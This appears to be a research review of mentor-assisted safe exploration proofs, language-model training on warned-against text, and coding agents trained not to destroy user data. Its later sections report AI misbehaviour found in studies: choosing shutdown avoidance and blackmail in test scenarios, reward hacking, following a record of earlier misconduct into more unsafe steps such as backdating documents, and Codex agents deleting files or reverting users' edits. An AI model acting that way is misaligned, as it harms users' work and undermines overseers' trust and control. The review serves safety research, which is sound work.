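Recordings of careful drivers contain few examples of construction closures, but a car that stops in front of one can ask a human mentor what to do. Several researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, an agent with a mentor can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

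No learning method can guarantee on its own that an agent will avoid irreversible failure. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows why with two possible worlds. In the first, action a is safe and action b leads to a trap, a state with no reward and no way out. In the second, b is safe and a leads to the trap. The agent must make its first choice before it has seen anything that differs between the worlds, so whatever algorithm it uses, it chooses a with the same probability p in both. Its chance of entering the trap on that choice is 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These add up to 1, so the chance is at least 50% in at least one of the worlds.

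An agent that refuses to try anything new might miss Heaven. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines the other extreme, asymptotically optimal agents. In every world that a computer could simulate, such an agent eventually acts as well as it still can from its current situation. It can never permanently stop testing an action. However often the action has turned out badly, there is a possible world, consistent with everything the agent has observed, in which one more try brings the highest reward forever.

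If each try carries even a small risk of destroying the agent, some try will eventually do so. Cohen and colleagues prove that, unless the true world does offer nearly perfect rewards forever, such an agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and because he never tested it, he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

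Some theorists avoid the problem by comparing the agent only with what it could still achieve from its present state. By that standard, an agent in Hell is a success, since no other action there would do better. The agent needs outside information to stay out of Hell. In the mirror-image worlds, one answer from a mentor who knows the safe action is enough.

### Survival as a product of chances

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces T situations in a row. In each one it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what the mentor would do. The payoff μ is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore a product:

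μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Learning theory usually adds up payoffs and requires only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero, which is too weak when a single failure can be catastrophic. If each of T steps carries an extra 1/T risk of catastrophe, the average extra risk vanishes as T grows, but the chance of at least one catastrophe approaches 63%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's to shrink to zero. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to shrink to zero, since otherwise the agent could ask every time.

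The agent never observes the payoffs, because people find out whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, and it will probably never meet exactly the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that advice carries over to similar situations, which they call local generalisation:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

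Here m(s) is the mentor's action in situation s, and L is a constant that limits how quickly the mentor's advice becomes less reliable as situations get further apart. If L = 0.5 and two situations are 0.01 apart, replacing the mentor's action in one with its action from the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.005.

### Why occasional questions can fail

Plaut and colleagues prove that even with local generalisation, an agent's chance of catastrophe can approach 100% if the share of steps on which it asks the mentor a question shrinks to zero. This is true even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

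In their proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two possible actions. They divide the range into equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe, and the other is slightly dangerous in the middle and harmless at the edges. Which action is safe varies between sections without any pattern, so the agent can't use the mentor's answer in one section to work out which action is safe in the next.

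With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent can only guess there. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of surviving all of them is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The argument works only if the number of sections is neither too small nor too large. With fewer than 1,000, the agent could ask about every one. With a million, local generalisation would keep each danger so small that an agent wrong at every step would still have about a 78% chance of surviving.

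The mentor in this example is hard to learn from because the mentor's policy has no pattern. The agent can stay safe if the policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. The VC dimension is a standard measure of how simple a class is. When there are two actions, it is the size of the largest set of situations for which every possible combination of actions matches some policy in the class.

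Policies of the form "brake if the car ahead is closer than x metres" have VC dimension 1. At any single gap, some of these policies brake and others do not, but none brakes at a larger gap and not at a smaller one. In the example with sections, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which increases without limit as T grows.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated in any small region. If they can arrive in the worst possible order, the proof instead assumes a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even the braking rules don't meet. Plaut and colleagues show that safety is still possible for some classes that don't meet it, but they leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough when the order can be the worst possible. They conclude that if an agent could learn a class of policies where catastrophe is impossible, it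 can also learn that class where catastrophe is possible, provided it can ask for help and transfer the answers to other situations.

### An algorithm that asks when a state looks unfamiliar

The 2025 paper covers only the avoidance of catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, which appeared in a journal in 2026, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor. The agent needs no resets and no prior knowledge of how its world works. It repeats these steps:

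1. It keeps a list of candidate policies, each with a weight, and draws a proposed action according to those weights.
2. Among the unfamiliar states in which it has already asked for help, it finds the nearest one where the mentor took the proposed action.
3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, or if there is none, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and stores the answer.
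4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. At randomly chosen steps it also asks the mentor as a check, and reduces the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.

The agent has to check the proposed action as well as the state. For example, it may be familiar with braking on a stretch of road but not with overtaking there.

The proof has three reductions, each turning a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. It starts with existing methods that make few mistakes when the mentor reveals the right action after every step. Plaut and colleagues show that such a method still works if the mentor answers at only about k random steps out of T, though the bound on its mistakes increases by a factor of roughly T/k.

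The next reduction adds the familiarity check. The random questions limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the familiarity check limits the harm each departure can do. Whenever the agent acts on its own, the mentor has taken the same action in a state no more than ε away. By local generalisation, the action therefore adds at most Lε to the risk. If the agent makes R mistakes, the total added risk is at most:

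L × ε × R

The last reduction derives a reward guarantee from the safety guarantee, without changing the algorithm. Avoiding catastrophe does not usually guarantee a high reward. For example, a car that never leaves its garage avoids every crash but makes no trips. But the agent never sees the payoffs, so the safety guarantee holds for any payoffs that satisfy local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues can therefore define the payoff as the chance that the next state belongs to a chosen set, such as the states from which high reward is still possible. The guarantee then means that the agent reaches such states nearly as often as the mentor would.

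The agent's regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. The proof splits this regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would be in and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. If the total added risk is at most R₂, the loss from worse states is at most R₂ per step, or T × R₂ over T steps. If the agent departs from the mentor's choice at most R₁ times on average, and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the loss from worse actions is at most R₁.

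For a million steps and states that differ in only one dimension, the proof sets k to about 31,600 and ε to 0.001. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the agent makes about 32 mistakes. With L = 1, each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so the total added risk is about 0.03. The agent also loses about 0.03 in reward per step.

### The cost of many dimensions

With n dimensions, the bounds on both total regret and the number of questions grow in proportion to:

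T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Dividing by T shows that the average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)). This factor goes to zero for every n, but much more slowly when n is large.

| Dimensions, n | Exponent | Factor after a million steps | Steps needed for a factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.03 | 10 thousand |
| 2 | 5/6 | 0.10 | 1 million |
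| 5 | 11/12 | 0.32 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 0.53 | 10²² |

With ten dimensions, the agent would ask the mentor at about half of its million steps, which saves little work compared with having a human watch constantly. Describing even a road with a few other cars takes more than ten numbers.

The figures also leave out constants and a logarithmic term. At a million steps, that term alone multiplies the regret bound by about 14 for a class of VC dimension 1, from 0.03 to more than 0.4. The theorem shows that an agent can be both safe and independent in the long run, but it can't be used to certify a particular machine for a particular number of hours.

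Progress is slow because the agent has to cover the space of possible states, not because some failures are irreversible. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko reached the same exponent in 2012 for a problem in which every error is recoverable. In a ten-dimensional state space, an agent has to collect answers across a vast number of small regions before most new states are close to one it knows. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent an initial dataset so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space. Recordings of careful drivers could provide this data, and the mentor could then concentrate on situations missing from the recordings.

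The list of candidate policies is another obstacle. When the policy class is infinite, the agent works with a finite list that approximates it. For a class of VC dimension d and a run of T steps, the bound on the list's length is (41T)^d, or about 10⁷⁶ policies when d = 10 and T is one million. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### What other proofs assume

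Earlier proofs avoid the cost of many dimensions by making different assumptions about the world or asking more of the mentor.

Kosoy calls the mentor an advisor, and assumes a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, meaning a state that makes the agent's loss grow in proportion to time, and must take the best action with at least some small probability. The agent acts on its own only if the advisor has some chance of taking the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise it lets the advisor decide.

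This lets the agent outperform its advisor. In a world without traps, even an advisor who acted at random would qualify, and the agent would still approach the best possible reward. The number of decisions it hands over grows only with the fourth root of its time horizon. But the bound grows with the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, so 100 hypotheses make it 1,000 times larger compared with a single hypothesis.

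*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of help. The agent names a policy, and the helper shows what would happen if the agent followed it from the current state. The helper has to know the consequences of actions but not which actions are best, so it could be an accurate simulator. In a large class of worlds, the agent's regret grows with the square root of T, and the number of simulated steps it requests grows only with the logarithm of T. Plaut and colleagues object that both bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and that in the worst case both grow in proportion to T.

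*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows far more complicated worlds. The agent selects its most probable models of the world, in order, until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. The probability that it defers to the mentor depends on how much better the mentor seems likely to do, and it always defers if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

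For any disaster that has never happened, there is a model that matches reality until the disaster and predicts zero reward forever after it. Nothing the agent observes beforehand can refute this model. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the model under consideration and very probably never causes the disaster, even if its designers never thought of that disaster. The disaster must be simple enough for one of the agent's models to represent. For the same reason, the agent also avoids harmless events that have never happened. In general, nobody can carry out the necessary calculations.

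Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to the mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions. The mentor can be mediocre, as long as people can trust the mentor not to cause the harm they are worried about. In a simple simulated world with irreversible states, Mentee did better than both its mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

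| Proof | The world | The mentor | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Finite states and hypotheses | Never enters a trap, sometimes takes the best action | Nearly the best possible reward |
| Maillard and colleagues | Finite states | Shows where a given policy leads | Low regret in a large class of worlds |
| Cohen and Hutter | Any world among the agent's models | Trusted not to cause the disaster | At least the mentor's level in the long run, probably without causing new kinds of event |
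| Cohen and colleagues | Any computable world | Trusted to explore safely | At least the mentor's level in the long run |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2026 | Infinitely many states, with measurable similarity | Has a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Nearly the mentor's reward, with a bound for each T |

The two long-run results compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's present state, so an agent already in a trap could satisfy them. The protection against traps for Cohen and Hutter's agent comes from the separate result about new events. Kosoy and the 2026 paper instead compare the agent with a policy that starts from the agent's initial state, so entering Hell counts fully against the agent.

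### Measuring similarity

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues requires the exact distance between the current state and earlier ones. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

The choice of measurements also matters. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 millimetres wide and the other 3.1 millimetres, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a distance based on width alone would wrongly treat the spots as similar. They reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart. They argue that the agent doesn't need to know that description or the constant L, because it only needs the distance to the nearest stored state. But whoever builds the distance measure still has to make it reflect differences in danger, including dangers that nobody has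 noticed yet.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to match the mentor every time. Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can do this while asking only occasional questions, even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Plaut, 2024) shows how a learned measure of similarity can fail. Trinh and Plaut trained agents on the coin-collecting game CoinRun, where an agent can learn a substitute goal that matches the real one only during training, such as running to the end of the level because the coin was always there. They then tested several rules for deciding when an agent should ask for help in unfamiliar levels.

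Asking consistently improved the agents' performance. However, rules based on an agent's internal state triggered questions only after the agent had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all. If so, the distance calculated from that state would be zero between two levels that differ only in the coin's position. Late questions still help in a game, where a wrong turn does little harm, but not when the first mistake is irreversible.

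### What the mentor knows

All of these guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole period, an agent that closely matches the mentor can have the same chance. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI there.

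The mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger, though. Cohen and Hutter point out that people avoid many complicated and dangerous sequences of actions because they would never think of them. Such a person might not stop an agent that began one, but could still safely demonstrate what to do instead. An overseer who blocks actions, as in the Atari experiments, has to recognise a dangerous action when the agent proposes it. Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking when an overseer can do this reliably, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

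Demonstrations are not safe when the mentor's ordinary behaviour is dangerous in an unfamiliar state. A driver who has never seen a flooded underpass may drive into one, and an agent that asks this driver will do the same. Asking more often does not help, because every answer contains the same mistake.

The 2026 proof also assumes that the mentor always takes the same action in the same state, and that the agent can observe everything relevant about that state. These assumptions do not both hold when the mentor is a doctor who responds to signs that are not recorded. The agent might see the doctor give conflicting answers for two patients who look identical to it, and could not tell which answer applied to the next such patient.

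### Time to ask

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor's answer always arrives before the agent has to act, and waiting does no harm. These assumptions are realistic for an AI system that plans an operation with a surgeon beside it, but less so for a moving car. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 90 metres while a person takes three seconds to understand the scene and answer. If the car brakes while it waits, the vehicle behind may hit it.

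The agent can also ask too late, even if the mentor answers instantly. Once the agent is in a dead end, the mentor can only show which action a safe person would take in a hopeless position. The familiarity check reduces this risk by making the agent ask about unfamiliar actions on the way there, but it examines only the current state and the proposed action. An agent with a slow mentor would also have to predict which unfamiliar states lay ahead and ask early enough to wait for an answer.

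Some agents will have no mentor to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that a capable mentor can be expensive or impractical at scale, and studies an agent that may decline to act when an input looks unfamiliar. Declining works only if doing nothing is safe. It often is for a language agent that stops before deleting a file, but not for a surgical robot halfway through an incision. The agent's regret bound also worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

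## Language models fine-tuned on text that warns against an act

An agent without a mentor may still have written advice, which is how people learn much of their caution. Most electricians have never seen anyone killed by a live wire, but all have read or heard about it. Language models train on more text than anyone could read, including accident reports, safety manuals and code with security warnings. If they learned from warnings as people do, developers could teach a model to avoid a disaster just by describing it.

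Mayne and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Negation Neglect*. They trained models on documents that made false claims and also called those claims false. The models mostly learned the claims.

### A warning does not reverse the training signal

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the loss:

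L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given the earlier tokens. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of texts.

Suppose a manual contains the sentence "Never delete the old backup before testing the new one." Fine-tuning on it lowers the loss by raising the probability the model gives to "delete the old backup" after the preceding words. The word "never" is part of the input and does not change the direction of the update. In ContraDICE, by contrast, the bad demonstrations enter the objective with a minus sign, so training pushes the agent away from them. A penalty on an agent's destructive tool calls has the same effect. A written warning works only if the model learns what it implies about the surrounding text and applies that later, when the warning is absent.

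### Belief in claims that the documents called false

Mayne and colleagues measured belief by how often a model's answers treated the false claims as true.

| What the model received | Belief in the false claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents that called the claims false | 88.6% |
| The same training with corrections added | 39.9% |
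| Training on sentences that contained the negation themselves | 0% and 7% in two tests |
| The documents with warnings, as reading matter and without training | 15.3% |

The warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase in belief. Belief was low when the model read the documents in context, as part of its input, which shows that it could understand the warnings. It lost most of that understanding when it was trained on the same text.

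Corrections helped more, but belief was still about 16 times its original level. Only putting the negation inside the sentence came close to solving the problem. For example, a document could read "The bridge collapsed in 1987. That report is false," or "The bridge did not collapse in 1987." Training on the first version makes the model more likely to produce the sentence "The bridge collapsed in 1987," which never appears in the second version. This is probably why the second version does so much less harm.

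A two-phase experiment examined why training leads to the false belief. In the first phase, the researchers got a model to fit the documents while still treating the claims as false, which shows that a model can learn the documents without believing them. In the second phase, they continued with ordinary training on the documents, and the model moved towards treating the claims as true. Belief in the claims is therefore the stable solution, and disbelief lasts only while something maintains it. This may be because a model that accepts a claim can use it to predict every sentence that depends on it, while a model that rejects the claim has to learn that these documents are an exception.

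Because of this instability, a model may pass a developer's test straight after learning a warning and then lose the lesson during later training, as the penalised Atari agents did.

To test harmful actions as well as false beliefs, Mayne and colleagues trained models on chats marked as examples of conduct to avoid. One model adopted the conduct, but not all the models they tested did, so the evidence that warnings fail is weaker for behaviour than for facts.

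### Insecure code with a warning above it

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, found a similar effect in programming. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on several kinds of text about security flaws, each mixed with clean code. He then asked the models for programs that could easily contain such flaws, for example ones that query a database.

| Fine-tuning data | Outputs with the insecure code |
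|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Prose about the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing mentions in fiction and news | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

Every output from the model trained on warnings included the warning format. The model had learned to write "DO NOT USE" and then write the code. A programmer reading the output would see the label, but the label would not protect an agent that runs its own code.

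Enkhbayar reports that the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is not statistically significant. But all the percentages in the table are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each condition may have had only 30 outputs. With samples that small, the true effect of the warnings could be anything from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 14. The results show that training on warned-against code is dangerous, but they don't rule out an effect from the warnings. The apparent harm from prose descriptions is even less certain, since it would amount to five extra outputs.

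Asking the trained model to write secure code, or to act as a security expert, did not help. Telling it that its training might be compromised reduced the insecure outputs to zero, but this requires someone to know about the problem first, and it may make the model refuse too much.

Enkhbayar also looked for a cause inside a second small model, Gemma-2-2B. One internal feature was about equally active when the model wrote insecure code with a warning and without one, and much less active when it wrote secure code. He concludes that the model does not separate describing a flaw from committing it. But both kinds of output contain the flawed code, so even a model that understood the warning perfectly would probably show some overlap. The experiments cover only code and models of 3 billion weights or fewer, which are tiny by current standards.

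### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that removing all bad examples from the training data can make a model harder to correct, although the results above seem to suggest removing them. They trained models with about 1 billion weights from scratch on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic.

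The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for two of these models on one of the tests. Steering means finding the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity the other way while the model writes.

| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
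| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The toxic text made the model worse without correction but better with it, and the benefit from steering was greatest when about 10% of the text was toxic. Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, but the model trained on toxic text needed only weak steering to beat the strongly steered clean model.

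Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for a harmless concept, pushing the activity one unit away from toxicity also shifts the harmless concept by 0.8. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature overlapped less with the others when the training data contained more examples of it. Training on toxic text may therefore give a model a representation of toxicity that overlaps less with other concepts, so a later correction can suppress it with less damage to them.

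The bad examples in this experiment taught the model to recognise toxicity, and a separate step, with its own signal, then steered the model away from it. In the warning experiments, a single step had to teach both recognition and avoidance, and its loss rewarded the model for reproducing the bad example. Toxic language is also a common and recoverable fault, so these results provide little evidence about a rare act that a model must never commit.

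### Rewriting the bad example

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite harmful text as lessons, conversations and other educational material that explains the harm. They told the model to make every sentence safe when read in isolation. This avoids the form that failed in *Negation Neglect*, where a complete harmful statement had a warning somewhere nearby.

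They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures and gave them ordinary safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, which is known to weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
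| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest text made the language model slightly less safe than using everything, whereas deleting the unsafe runs usually made agents safer on the offline robot benchmarks. A robot that copies safe runs can often stay in situations those runs cover, but anyone can type a harmful request to a language model, and a model trained without text on the subject has not learned how to respond. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found that safe text alone produced the least safe models before any fine-tuning. In their tests of ordinary text generation, the safest models started with safe text, and the rewritten material was introduced after 20% or 60% of training.

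Maini and colleagues also found a use for plain warning labels. They scattered a special marker through harmful passages during pretraining, so the model learned to predict the marker wherever text was turning harmful. While the model wrote an answer, a search program looked one token ahead and dropped the half of the candidate continuations most likely to produce the marker. This reduced harmful compliance to about 8%. The marker worked because the program acted on the model's prediction of it, much as a blocker acts on its classifier's score. When the researchers introduced the marker only during fine-tuning, harmful compliance after the mathematics training was about 30%.

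### Accounts of AI systems that behave well

Another approach is to train on text that describes the right action in a dangerous situation. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was harmful but useful to an AI with its own goals, such as avoiding a shutdown.

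A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the data reduced this to 31%. Adding accounts of AI systems that misbehaved raised it to 51%, while adding accounts of AI systems that behaved well cut it to 9%. The accounts of good behavior also reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6% in scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents. The accounts of misbehavior made no difference in those scenarios.

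Many of the good accounts describe an AI that considers the harmful action, explains what is wrong with it and does something else. The model still reads about the harmful action, but it learns to predict a sequence that ends in the safe one, so reducing the loss also encourages caution.

The difference partly survived later training in helpfulness and safety. When instructed to behave well, the model trained on accounts of good behaviour chose the harmful action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on accounts of bad behaviour also ended up safer than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to correct, as Li and colleagues found with toxic text. But choosing between two written options is much easier than acting safely over a long task. The accounts of good behaviour also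 did not stop models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful data.

Giving reasons also seems to matter. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic fine-tuned a Claude model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down a chance to act unethically. This reduced misconduct in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI's answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, misconduct fell to about 3%. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%.

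### Knowing a rule without following it

A model can learn to recite written guidance and still act against it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional shipping charter with seven rules. They then trained it to choose crews, using 8,192 examples in which the crew that satisfied the charter was also the cheapest. When the cheapest crew later violated the charter, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 164 of the training examples (2%) showed someone choosing the cheapest crew against the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before.

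The documents about the charter also raised compliance less for rules that the later examples never demonstrated. Training on them raised compliance with those rules from 19% to 53% in the larger of two models and from 26% to 37% in the smaller one. The gain shrank when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them. Warnings about rare disasters are likely to be less effective too, because developers will have few demonstrations to go with them.

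Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap when they tried to change a model's associations with reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They trained the model on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, so that learning to hack would not make it misaligned in other ways. The model spoke of reward hacking more favourably, but training it to hack still made it broadly misaligned. Telling the model during that later training that hacking was acceptable did prevent the broader misalignment. The documents worked better for creating new associations than for overriding existing ones.

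### A reminder beside the action

Models understand warnings better when they read them than when they train on them, so developers can show an agent the warning at the moment it acts. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, with reading a record as the irreversible act. The agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can rule out the change it needs.

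In one of the 60 stories, a troupe needs a dragon head for a parade, and there is a 70% chance that someone left it behind. The agent can go back and load it. The agent also has to read a notice to learn which gate to send the troupe to, and it can look at a photograph that shows whether the head was left behind. If the agent reads only the notice, it can always succeed. If it looks at the photograph first, there is a 70% chance that it sees the head on its stand and can no longer load it, so its chance of success falls to 30%.

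Thirty of the stories contain a trap like the photograph. The table shows how often three models read the trap when they had only the rule, when every record also had the reminder "reading this record can make some changes impossible", and when each record had a note listing what reading it would lock.

| Model | Rule only | Same reminder on every record | Specific note on each record |
|---|---|---|---|
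| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 6% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 1% | 0% |

Adding one similar sentence to the rule, just below the list of records, prevented about half of the trap reads by the two Claude models and a third of Luna's. The general reminder worked about as well as the specific notes, even though it appeared on every record, including harmless ones. With the reminder, the models still read the records they needed in at least 95% of attempts, so it did not simply discourage them from reading.

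The models already had the knowledge they needed. After reading a trap, they almost always gave up the blocked change or tried it while predicting that it would fail. In one story, Haiku worked out that acting immediately would succeed 60% of the time and that reading the record first could make success impossible, but it read the record without comparing the two options. The reminders made the models consider the consequence before they acted.

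Reminders did not work for every model. The older GPT-4o mini read the trap 72% of the time with only the rule and 81% with specific notes. DeepSeek Flash read it only 4% of the time without reminders, so it hardly needed them.

The stories are short and artificial, and they state the consequences of reading more clearly than most real tasks would. Rewording the rule raised Sonnet's rate by 21 percentage points, so the exact figures depend heavily on phrasing. Zhang suggests attaching reminders to the descriptions of an agent's tools, but did not test this.

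### Past misconduct as a precedent

An agent's context can also contain a record of what went wrong earlier. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave 17 models 100 scenarios in which the agent had already taken three harmful actions, such as buying a leaked exam paper and studying from it. Each model then had to choose among two safe and two unsafe next steps. The record did not label the earlier actions as mistakes.

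With a neutral instruction, four leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4) never chose an unsafe step. They stopped the misconduct or sent the matter to someone for review. With an added sentence instructing them to stay consistent with the earlier strategy, they chose an unsafe step 91 to 98% of the time. They sometimes went further than the misconduct in the record, for instance by backdating a document to hide that a student had discarded inconvenient data.

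With the added sentence but three safe earlier actions, no model chose an unsafe step more than 8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so at most 3% of the time after one unsafe action but 76% after two. Smaller models from the same companies were mostly less affected, perhaps because they are worse at picking up a pattern from a few examples. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 14% and GPT-5.4 nano 7%.

Some models treated the record as a precedent even without the added sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose an unsafe step 76% of the time under the neutral instruction, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 48% of the time. Developers can't assume that an agent will take a log of past failures as a warning, especially if another part of the system prompts it to continue what came before.

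The exact rates are less certain than the pattern. In a second set of runs with three unsafe actions, Opus 4.7 chose an unsafe step only about 70% of the time. The scenarios are short, the models did not carry out their choices, and Rodríguez Salgado switched off their extended reasoning where possible. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The study did not test any countermeasures, such as marking the earlier actions as mistakes that the agent must not repeat.

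## Coding and tool-using agents trained not to destroy data

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a computer, so it can destroy data. It can practise more safely than a self-driving car, because developers can copy a project onto a disposable computer and let the agent damage the copy. OpenAI has used simulated practice to train its Codex coding models to leave users' work alone. In July 2026, one of its newer models still deleted users' files, mostly through a kind of mistake that OpenAI does not mention in its published accounts of this training.

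### A simulated user who keeps editing

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a safety report on a Codex model, gives "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" as examples of simple instructions that can hide dangerous operations. An agent might carry out the first with `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, and the second with `git reset --hard`, which discards any changes not yet committed to Git, a program that stores past versions of files. Both commands can destroy the only copy of a user's work.

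OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. Suppose an agent is fixing a bug while the user rewrites a paragraph in the same file. The agent may see a change it didn't make, take it for an error, and restore the old version, which erases the user's rewrite.

The training reproduces this situation with a simulated user, who makes conflicting edits while the agent works on a task. The agent earns a reward if it finishes the task without reverting those edits. Attempts that revert an edit earn no reward, so over many attempts the agent becomes less likely to revert edits. The agent still learns from its own failures, but no real user loses work.

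GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was trained not to destroy data, scored 0.75 on OpenAI's test of whether a model preserves users' changes, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. It probably differed from its predecessors in other ways too, so the training may not explain the whole gain. A score of 0.75 still leaves considerable room for destroyed work, though the test was built to provoke it.

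OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describe the same training for the next two models. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex command-line program for the agent to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

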